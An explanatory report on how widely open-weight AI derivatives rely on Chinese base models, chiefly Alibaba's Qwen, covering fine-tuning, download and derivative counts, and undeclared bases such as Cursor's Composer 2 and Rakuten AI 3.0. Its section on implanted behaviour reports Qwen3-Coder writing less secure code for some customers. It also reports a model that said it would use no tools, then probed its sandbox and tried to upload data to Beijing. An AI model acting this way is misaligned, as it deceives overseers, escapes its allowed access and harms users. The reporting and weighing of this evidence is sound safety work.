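# Reliance on Chinese base models among open-weight AI models and their derivatives

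## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the rise of Chinese bases

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output for a given input. A small language model has a few billion of them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) distinguishes open-weight release from strict open-source release, which few developers offer and which also includes the training data and code.

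Most people who build on open-weight models adapt a base model that a company has already trained. Here, "base model" means any published model that others build on, including versions that already follow instructions, though researchers sometimes reserve the term for a network that has only learned to continue text. Since 2025 the usual base has been Chinese, most often one of the Qwen models from Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company. By February 2026 about 70% of new derivatives descended from Chinese models, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models.

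### Why people adapt models instead of training them

Developers adapt existing models because it costs much less than training new ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba published in September 2024, has about 7.6 billion weights, and Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or roughly 8 × 10²³ operations for this model (6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion). A thousand data-center chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need more than three weeks to do that. One such chip could train the finished model further on 10 million tokens of customer emails in about 20 minutes. A developer who adapts the model also avoids the cost of collecting the original data and of the training runs that failed.

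Most of these models are shared through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models much as GitHub hosts software. Each model has a page with its weight files, a description and a license. A program can fetch the weights by name, so a developer can begin switching a product to a different base by changing one line of code. Uploaders can also name a derivative's parent model in a tag. Researchers use these tags to trace which models were derived from which, though uploaders decide what to write in them.

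### Four ways to make a derivative, and distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new examples. A developer might collect several thousand customer questions with good answers. Training on them shifts the weights, usually by small amounts, until such answers become more likely. The result is a complete new set of 7.6 billion weights. Fine-tuning all of them takes several times as much memory as running the model, because training stores extra numbers for every weight.

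An adapter avoids most of that expense. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. One typical matrix in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct measures 3,584 by 3,584 and holds 12.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 114,688, less than 1% as many. The resulting file is small, but it only works with the original model, so anyone who runs a Qwen adapter also runs all of Qwen.

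Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, without further training. The weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct take up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Volunteers upload so many of these compressed copies that Lambert and Brand exclude the most common formats from their derivative counts.

Merging combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights. Suppose one developer has fine-tuned the checkpoint for mathematics and another for medicine. If *W*₀ is the original weights and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the fine-tuned versions, a simple merge is *W*₀ + *a*(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + *b*(*W*₂ − *W*₀), where *a* and *b* set how much of each specialty to keep. This works because both fine-tuned versions are still close to *W*₀, whereas averaging two unrelated models usually produces nonsense.

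In distillation, a student model trains on answers written by a teacher model, without copying the teacher's weights. The two can come from different companies and have different designs. The best-known case combines distillation with fine-tuning. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, along with smaller models that imitate it. Meinhardt and colleagues describe these as students of R1 that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B therefore gets its weights from Alibaba and much of its manner of reasoning from DeepSeek. A family tree that tracks only weights omits its descent from R1.

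### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, the model family of the American company Meta. Through most of 2023, Llama and the early releases of the French company Mistral were the usual base models. By the end of that year, Mistral led with two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Meta took the lead in 2024, when it released Llama 3 in April and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. In the second half of the year, Llama gained more new derivatives than ever before.

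Qwen2.5 appeared in September 2024 and began to draw developers away from both. Qwen3 followed in April 2025, the same month as Meta's Llama 4, and from May 2025 Qwen accounted for 40% or more of new derivatives. Lambert and Brand also report a Qwen lead as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam uploads their filter missed, so September 2024 is the safer date for the start of Qwen's rise.

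Qwen's most obvious advantage was its range of sizes. Qwen3 came in eight, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, so a developer could prototype on a laptop and then move to a larger model of the same family. Alibaba added versions for code, mathematics and images, and Lambert and Brand count 66 Qwen3 models. Alibaba also kept releasing new generations, with Qwen2 in June 2024, Qwen2.5 three months later, Qwen3 in spring 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes Qwen's influence more to this steady expansion and the repeated reuse of its models as components than to any single version.

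More permissive licenses also helped. Alibaba had restricted the use of the 3-billion- and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, but it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. DeepSeek also loosened its terms between V3, released in December 2024, and R1, which has the equally permissive MIT license. The trend has not been uniform, however, as Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 under its own Qwen Community License (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026).

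Performance probably explains only part of the rise of Chinese base models. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because users default to the best model available. But Qwen's rise among derivatives had begun three months earlier, and the model that took the lead on Arena was DeepSeek V3, which is far too large for most developers to fine-tune. Meinhardt and colleagues add that leaderboards can be gamed, and that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, cheap to run and good enough. Someone picking a 7-billion-weight base cares about the quality of the models available at that size, and Alibaba offered new ones more often than its rivals did.

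Unlike Qwen, DeepSeek concentrates on a few very large models. R1 uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token. This reduces computation but not storage. At 8 bits per weight, the model still takes up about 671 gigabytes, so most people use it through a hosting service. According to Lambert and Brand's figures, DeepSeek leads downloads of models above 250 billion weights, while Qwen leads below 10 billion, where most downloading and adapting takes place.

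One exception is Cogito v2.1, which the American company Deep Cogito made by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) calls it the leading U.S. open-weight model at its release in November 2025. Still, a hidden trait in a Qwen model would spread mainly through copied weights, while one in a DeepSeek model would spread most widely through distillation.

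### Implanted behavior and the public evidence

An implanted behavior is one that a publisher deliberately trained into a model and did not disclose. It may appear only in response to a trigger, which is a particular input or circumstance.

A coding model might write less secure programs whenever the prompt names a certain customer. If the publisher secretly trained it to do this, the behavior is implanted. If the training data happened to link that customer's name with sloppy code, it is an accidental flaw. If the publisher had announced that the model would not properly serve that customer, it is a disclosed policy, however objectionable. The programs could be identical in all three cases, which differ in the publisher's intent and candor, and neither can be determined from the weights.

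Political censorship falls somewhere between a stated policy and a hidden implant, because Chinese rules openly require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" but a publisher may not list the affected topics. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 on research showing that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The finding shows that a publisher's political constraints can end up in the weights, but it is not evidence of sabotage or spying.

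**As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a deliberate hidden behavior of that kind in a released Chinese base model.** Researchers have implanted such behaviors in their own test models, so they are possible. Two findings from October 2026 come closest, but neither shows that the behavior was deliberate.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the request named a U.S. defense contractor instead of a Chinese one. When the customer was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, the risk that one user of the finished application could see other users' secrets was 28% higher. These are relative increases, so the first could be a rise from about 5% to 6% or from about 50% to 60%. Luria works at Hirundo, a company that sells modifications to AI models. Hirundo then altered the weights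 to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This is decent evidence that the difference comes from the weights, though Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result. It does not show that anyone at Alibaba intended the difference, because training a model to treat some groups as politically suspect could make its code for them worse as a side effect.

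The second finding looked more like espionage. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was supposed to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. But just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and issued a command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the connection. Fewer than one in 100,000 calls were of this kind, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), and a fresh run of the same task produced a correct rule.

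Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberately designed or left over from training. Developers train agents, models that carry out actions on a computer, in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model trained in them could later do the same without being asked. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that his company's own models can get very creative in trying to leave their test environments, as Сизов (2026) relays from TechCrunch in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*.

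Critics also found the evidence thin. Cohere had published a single record of the event, and nobody had run Llama or another model through the same setup for comparison. Cornelißen reports that the storage address did not exist when the news site VentureBeat queried it, although it may have existed during the test. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times and let the model fill in the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A channel built to steal data would need to send the data somewhere its builder controls, so the variation counts against a fixed secret address.

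Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that the replays begin after the model has already started the command, so they cannot measure how often it would start one unprompted. Wes judges the incident an unsafe action but not a proven backdoor, which seems right.

The lack of proof is weak reassurance because tests can easily miss rare behavior. If a behavior occurs in one call in 100,000, a test of 1,000 calls has about a 1% chance of catching it, and a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. A behavior with a secret trigger would be even harder to find, because ordinary prompts might never set it off, however many the tester tried.

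Outsiders may never learn what a publisher intended, but they can study how much of what people have built on a widely used base would inherit a behavior implanted in it, and how hard it would be for those people to switch to another base.

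## What download counts show

Most attempts to measure how many people depend on Chinese base models start with Hugging Face downloads. By this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. But published estimates of the Chinese share range from 17% to 56%, because they cover different models and periods, and only some exclude repeat downloads.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

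Developers split a large model's weights into pieces, so its page can hold dozens of files. To avoid counting one user dozens of times, Hugging Face picks a "query file" for each model, usually a short settings file named config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every web request for that file adds one download, including HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as the file's size. Software often sends a HEAD request to check whether its saved copy is current, so a developer who restarts a program ten times can add ten downloads without fetching the weights again.

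A different rule applies to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on personal computers. Each GGUF file counts as a separate download, so someone who downloads eight compressed versions of a model from one page adds eight to the count.

The public totals also do not show how many people download a model. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the site does not merge repeat downloads by the same user. A publisher can pay for detailed download logs for its own models, so Alibaba could estimate how many different users download Qwen, but outsiders cannot.

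Automated testing probably inflates the totals most. Many software teams rerun their tests after every change to the code, often on a fresh machine that has to download the model again. A project that does this 40 times a day adds 1,200 downloads a month, even if nobody uses the model for anything else. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its tests download OPT-125M, an old and very small model with little real use.

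The most-downloaded model on Hugging Face is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences. It had 255.4 million downloads in the 30 days to July 9, 2026, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. That is about 100 every second, and machines almost certainly made most of those requests.

Other habits lower the count. A bank that downloads Qwen once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, and Hugging Face doesn't count their customers' use of those copies. It also doesn't count downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. Since many Chinese developers presumably use ModelScope, Hugging Face's figures probably understate the use of Chinese models inside China.

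The counters can also be wrong. In June 2026, a user who recorded all-time download totals every day noticed that some were falling. The total for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 10.4%. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a Hugging Face employee called this a known issue that the company was working on.

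### Four estimates of the Chinese share

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and assign each to a region by where its publisher is headquartered. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, or 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, use a much broader dataset, which includes 851,000 models of every kind, from image generators to speech recognizers. Internal logs let them count at most one download per user per model per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organizations received 17.1% of downloads and those from American organizations received 15.8%.

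The same researchers run a public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's public counts and so includes repeat downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the dashboard, in which the Chinese share is 44.2% in 2025. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026, and the American share as 36.5%.

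| Source | Period | What it counts | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | New models of all kinds, without same-day repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Models on Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% |
| Public dashboard, via The Decoder | 2025 | Models of all kinds in their first year, with repeats | 44.2% | 27.9% |
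| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models, with repeats | 56% | 35% |

### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference comes from models not attributed to any country. In Longpre and colleagues' data, individual users with no stated affiliation receive 33.8% of downloads, and online groups with members in many countries receive 23.8%. The remaining 42.4% go to organizations with a known home country. China's 17.1% of all downloads is 40% of that remainder, and the United States' 15.8% is 37%.

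These shares are very close to Hugging Face's 41% and 36.5%, so Hugging Face probably excluded most of the unaffiliated uploads. Its two figures add up to 77.5%, which would leave only 22.5% for unaffiliated uploads, but they receive more than half of all downloads.

Users and online groups account for 21.1% of downloads on the dashboard. Excluding them here too raises the Chinese share from 44.2% to 56% and the American share from 27.9% to 35%. Lambert and Brand, who also exclude these uploaders because they track only models from named organizations, report almost exactly the same split. The close match is partly coincidence, because the dashboard also covers image and speech models and a shorter period.

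Many unaffiliated uploads are copies of company models, so it makes sense to leave them out when measuring whose weights people run. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, which repackages models for use on personal computers, alone receives 16.4% of downloads. Their list of the ten most popular new models includes a compressed Qwen2.5 and a repackaged version of Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video generator. The 17.1% figure covers only what Chinese organizations uploaded themselves, so it is better read as a minimum.

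Repeat downloads explain much of the gap between 17% and 44%. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 alone. Longpre and colleagues, who drop same-day repeats, count 2.2 billion downloads for all countries over more than five years, so most of the requests in the public totals must be repeats. Removing them lowers the Chinese share, which suggests that users repeat downloads of Chinese models more often than those of other models. Timing also explains some of the gap, because the dashboard's figures include the last months of 2025, when Chinese models were gaining quickly.

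Removing repeat downloads changes which Chinese company leads. In Longpre and colleagues' data, which exclude repeats, DeepSeek has 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, which include them, Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, while DeepSeek had 128 million in January. DeepSeek leads in the first dataset partly because that dataset covers an earlier period, which includes the sudden popularity of R1, and partly because many people get Qwen through repackagers. But a small Qwen model is a natural choice for automated tests, so Qwen's lead in the second dataset probably exaggerates its lead in users.

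Counts also differ in whether they include embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning. These models are small, and people keep using old ones for years. Friedman looked at the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026 and found that embedding models and similar search tools received about 28% of downloads, compared with 17.6% for text generators. Google's BERT, published in 2018, is still among the most-downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' all-time figures. Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models, which removes many older American models from their count.

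Longpre and colleagues reduce the weight of old models in another way, by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Even with this rule, the Chinese share is 6.3% for the whole period since June 2020, because Chinese companies published few popular models in the early years.

The Chinese share also depends on the period within Lambert and Brand's data. Chinese models had 97 million of 339 million downloads by March 2025, or 29%, and 56% of the total a year later. They accounted for about 1.05 billion of the roughly 1.7 billion downloads added in between, or 62%. This 62% is the most useful of all these figures for judging whose language models developers have been downloading recently.

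This figure is probably somewhat too high. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their data up to July 2025, but not from later data. Since most Chinese downloads came after that date, any remaining spikes would raise the Chinese total most. Longpre and colleagues also find China ahead with a much stricter way of counting, so the lead does not depend on those spikes.

### Alibaba's claim of three billion

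Hugging Face published a newer count in August 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen models had 2.045 billion downloads so far that year, almost five times Google's 418 million and nine times Meta's 227 million.

Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* treats this as an exaggeration of Hugging Face's figure, but the two numbers probably cover different periods. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported more than 1 billion Qwen downloads on January 22, 2026. Adding the 2.045 billion from 2026 gives about 3 billion, or slightly less, because both figures include the first three weeks of January.

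*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describes Qwen's 3 billion downloads as a cumulative total. Rai writes instead that Qwen reached 3 billion "in the past six months". Hugging Face's count supports CCPIT's description. The site recorded only 2.045 billion downloads in seven and a half months, so Rai's version would require at least another billion from other sites.

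The starting figure is uncertain, however. Nine days before KrASIA's report, *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) gave the Qwen team's own total for Hugging Face as 700 million. Qwen was gaining roughly 90 million downloads a month, so nine days of growth cannot explain the difference. Starting from 700 million, the all-time total on Hugging Face would be about 2.7 billion. CCPIT also says that the 3 billion covers all platforms, including ModelScope, and the lower starting point would leave about 300 million downloads for platforms other than Hugging Face.

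### Small models and a few popular checkpoints

In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion weights receive about three quarters of all downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone receive a third. Across all kinds of models, the 2026 revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts the median download in 2025 at 406 million weights, fewer than the smallest Qwen3 model has.

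The mean, by contrast, was 20.8 billion weights, because a few very large models raise it. If 97 of every 100 downloads were of a model with 0.4 billion weights and the other three were of DeepSeek R1, the mean would be about 20.5 billion.

Downloads also concentrate on a few checkpoints. As of May 23, 2026, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that also accepts images, led Lambert and Brand's lists with 206.8 million downloads. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 175 million, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 152.4 million, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 133.8 million and Qwen3-0.6B 108 million. The most-downloaded model above 250 billion weights, R1, had 24.8 million. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs combined.

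This concentration means that a few automated systems constantly fetching one small Qwen model could inflate the Chinese total by millions. It also means that a behavior implanted in four Qwen checkpoints would be present in models with more than 620 million recorded downloads.

Longpre and colleagues report that 2,875 models received 49.6% of all downloads on Hugging Face. They built this sample by taking the 200 most-downloaded models of each week over five years. Hugging Face gives the same percentage for the top 200 models alone, which looks like a mistake. The true figure for 200 models over that period must be lower, though downloads are still heavily concentrated. In Friedman's snapshot of a single month, the top 100 models received 53.4% of the downloads that went to the top 3,000.

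### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because small models collect so many downloads, raw totals say little about how well a large model is doing. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) therefore compares each model with popular models of similar size at the same age:

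RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D*(*m*, *t*) is the number of downloads that model *m* has collected *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*) is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class *b* had collected at that age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-ranked model. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place instead of an average because one extremely popular model can raise its class's average about tenfold.

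Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff at that age for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the same series, had 2.2 million downloads after 30 days but scored 10.1, because the cutoff for its class was only about 218,000. DeepSeek V3.2 had 114,000 downloads at the same age and scored 0.52.

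RAM scores are less one-sided than download totals. Qwen3.5 scored well at every size Lambert and Brand tested, but some large American models scored higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had a score of 20.3 after 180 days.

The cutoffs also rise at different rates for small and large models. Dividing the published downloads by the published scores gives a cutoff after one week of about 61,000 downloads for the largest class and 24,000 for models with 1 to 5 billion weights. After 90 days, the cutoffs are about 1.1 million for the largest class and 3.4 million for the 1 to 5 billion class. Many people seem to download a very large model when it comes out, while developers build small models into software that keeps downloading them.

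RAM corrects for a model's size and age but not for the growth of Hugging Face. Some of the models used to set the cutoffs came out when the site had far fewer users, which makes it easier for a new release to score above 1. The scores still depend on raw download counts, so automated tests can raise them too.

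## Counting derivatives and tracing undeclared base models

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads of what developers build on, because a derivative shows that somebody changed a model and published the result, while a download shows only that a machine requested a file. The Chinese lead is larger in derivatives than in downloads, and nearly all of it comes from Alibaba's models. But the counts depend on uploaders naming the model they started from, and several companies that released prominent models in 2026 did not.

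### Building a family tree from tags

Most models on Hugging Face have a model card, a text file that describes the model. It opens with a block of machine-readable fields, and in one of them, base_model, the uploader can name the model's parent. TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, lists three parents, because the model is a merge:

DeepSeek-R1-0528 + (RakutenAI-3.0 − DeepSeek-V3-0324)

TylorShine subtracts DeepSeek V3 from RakutenAI to isolate the latter's skill in Japanese, then adds the difference to R1.

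Hugging Face turns the field into a tag, such as base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To build a family tree, a researcher collects every model's tags, links each model to its declared parents, and follows the links up to a model with no declared parent. That model is the root of a tree that includes all its descendants. A merge can belong to several trees.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives. Only 18 descend directly from IBM's model, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized copies. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes. Counting only direct descendants would therefore find 12% of Granite's derivatives.

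Most trees are broad and shallow, though a few lineages run to nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 40,922 chains that also include a grandparent. About one fine-tune in five therefore started from another fine-tune. One in 17 also has a great-grandparent.

Information about a model's origin gets lost as developers build derivatives from it. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child has a different license from its parent. Google's Gemma license, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms, but derivatives most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with automatically generated text. A third of all models have no card, and those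 rarely appear in any family tree.

Laufer and colleagues also report that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. They compared the models' tags and descriptions, not their weights or answers, so the finding has little bearing on hidden behavior.

### What the filters remove

Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its tag names a language model they track and it has had more than five downloads. They also leave out copies in GGUF and in MLX, a similar format for Apple computers. Each of these rules changes the result.

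Dropping repackaged copies has the largest effect on the totals. If all 13 of Granite's quantized derivatives were GGUF or MLX files, the rule would cut its direct derivatives from 18 to five. Lambert and Brand note that such copies are especially common for small, popular models, so including them would probably raise Qwen's count. Excluding them makes sense when measuring what developers adapt, but they matter a great deal when tracing the spread of an implanted behavior, because a compressed copy of Qwen can carry that behavior too.

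The download minimum removes abandoned experiments, but it does little to stop spam. A script can get a worthless upload past the filter by requesting its settings file six times. This may be how the spam of June 2024 got through.

Counting only models that tag a tracked parent leaves out some indirect derivatives. If a developer fine-tunes somebody else's fine-tune of Qwen and tags only that intermediate model, the new model isn't counted. Going by the proportion Laufer and colleagues found, about a fifth of fine-tunes could be missing for this reason. Nobody has published whether Qwen's descendants are more or less likely than Llama's to be missing, so the omission could raise or lower either family's share.

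### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share rose from 25% in November 2023 to a peak of 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. Europe's share, which in practice means Mistral's, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in January 2026.

All Chinese publishers together had 70% in February 2026, which leaves about one percentage point for DeepSeek, Moonshot and every other Chinese lab. Among derivatives, then, reliance on Chinese base models is almost entirely reliance on Alibaba. However, a fine-tune of one of DeepSeek's Qwen-based R1 distillations would presumably count as a DeepSeek derivative.

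The 69% figure also covers only February, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Qwen's share had grown only slowly since May 2025, from about 40%, while Llama and Gemma each kept about 10%. Qwen leads even without the February figure, but 69% probably overstates its normal share.

Hugging Face's August 2026 report counts derivatives accumulated over the years rather than new ones. According to a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times as many as Meta and 4.7 times as many as Llama. These ratios imply about 58,000 derivatives for Meta, of which about 32,000 are from Llama and 26,000 from its other models. Google had 82,506. Alibaba's share of the combined total for Alibaba, Google and Meta is 52%.

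This is lower than 69% partly because the total includes derivatives from years when few people used Qwen. Google's count presumably also includes descendants of older models such as BERT, which Lambert and Brand don't track. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 38,000 to 45,000 in all, so more than a quarter of its derivatives were less than eight months old.

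In an emailed statement that Fortune (2026) reported, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives above 300,000, about twice the 151,448 that CCPIT gives for Hugging Face alone. CCPIT's description implies that the rest are elsewhere, perhaps on Alibaba's own ModelScope, which would then need to host about as many Qwen derivatives as Hugging Face. That is possible, but Alibaba has not explained its method and may count copies that Hugging Face does not, so the smaller number is safer to use.

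Even so, the smaller number probably leaves out some models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. The third-largest source of derivatives in the report is Unsloth, an account that republishes other companies' models in compressed or ready-to-train form. Many of its uploads are copies of Qwen. Hugging Face may credit a model built from one of these copies to Unsloth, even though the weights come from Alibaba.

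### Cursor's Composer 2

Tags can only describe models that people upload. The American company Cursor offers its Composer models as part of its popular programming tool, so they don't appear in these derivative counts.

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was a derivative. According to VentureBeat, a developer named Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's internet traffic through a proxy, a program that relays and displays the data passing between an application and a server. One request contained the model's internal name, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

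A name alone is weak evidence, since engineers can call a model anything. But Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later described the process. Cursor's research team chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after testing how well candidates knew coding, predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state. It also considered how efficiently each would run. The team then trained Kimi further on a large body of text, mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks and applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

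Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. That share doesn't show which of Kimi's behaviors Composer 2 inherited, though VentureBeat takes it as a sign that the base matters less than people might think. Cursor started training from Moonshot's weights, and a behavior that never came up in its coding tasks would have received no direct correction.

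Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorized commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor probably kept quiet about using Kimi for commercial reasons, as VentureBeat suggests, because investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion partly as an AI research company. Cursor has since begun to train models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

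Fynn's discovery depended on an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn would have found nothing if Cursor had renamed the model and encrypted its traffic more carefully. Nobody knows how many other products have an undeclared Chinese base, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

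### Disputes over sovereign models

Several governments fund "sovereign" AI models to make their countries less dependent on foreign suppliers. Funding or national pride then depends on whether a developer started from someone else's weights, so outsiders have an incentive to check.

The Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, whose training was partly subsidized by the government, on March 17. Rakuten credited "the best from the open-source community", but neither the announcement nor the model card names a base model. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that within a day, developers found the model type "deepseek_v3" in the settings file. The dimensions also matched DeepSeek V3 exactly, with 61 layers and 7,168 numbers in each internal vector. Both models have 671 billion weights,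 37 billion of them active for each token.

A settings file only describes a model's architecture, which DeepSeek published for anyone to use, so Rakuten could in principle have trained its own weights for the same design. That is unlikely, because training 671 billion weights from scratch would be a notable achievement and Rakuten never claimed it. Rakuten also left out DeepSeek's MIT license at first and later added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. TylorShine's merge is further evidence that Rakuten built on V3, since subtracting V3 from Rakuten's model makes sense only if one descends from the other. Both sets of weights are public, so comparing them directly could settle the question.

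Rakuten says it also used its own Japanese and English data, so King of Computer Media goes too far in calling the model a simple rebrand. But a family tree based on Rakuten's model card would show the model as a Japanese root with no Chinese ancestor. This barely affects overall statistics, because the card showed only 81 downloads in a month.

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project had a stricter rule, requiring teams to start from freshly initialized weights and do the training themselves. On January 15, 2026, the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud, one of five finalists, because its model contained video and audio encoders with another developer's weights. An encoder converts images or sound into numbers that the language model can process. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that officials told reporters that using an outside encoder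 is common, but that Naver had kept the weights frozen, without further training. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. Naver had disclosed the reuse in its technical report, so the dispute was about the rules rather than concealment.

The more instructive case was an accusation that failed. On January 1, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs another Korean AI company, claimed that Solar Open 100B, from the finalist Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signal between layers, and found 96.8% similarity in some places.

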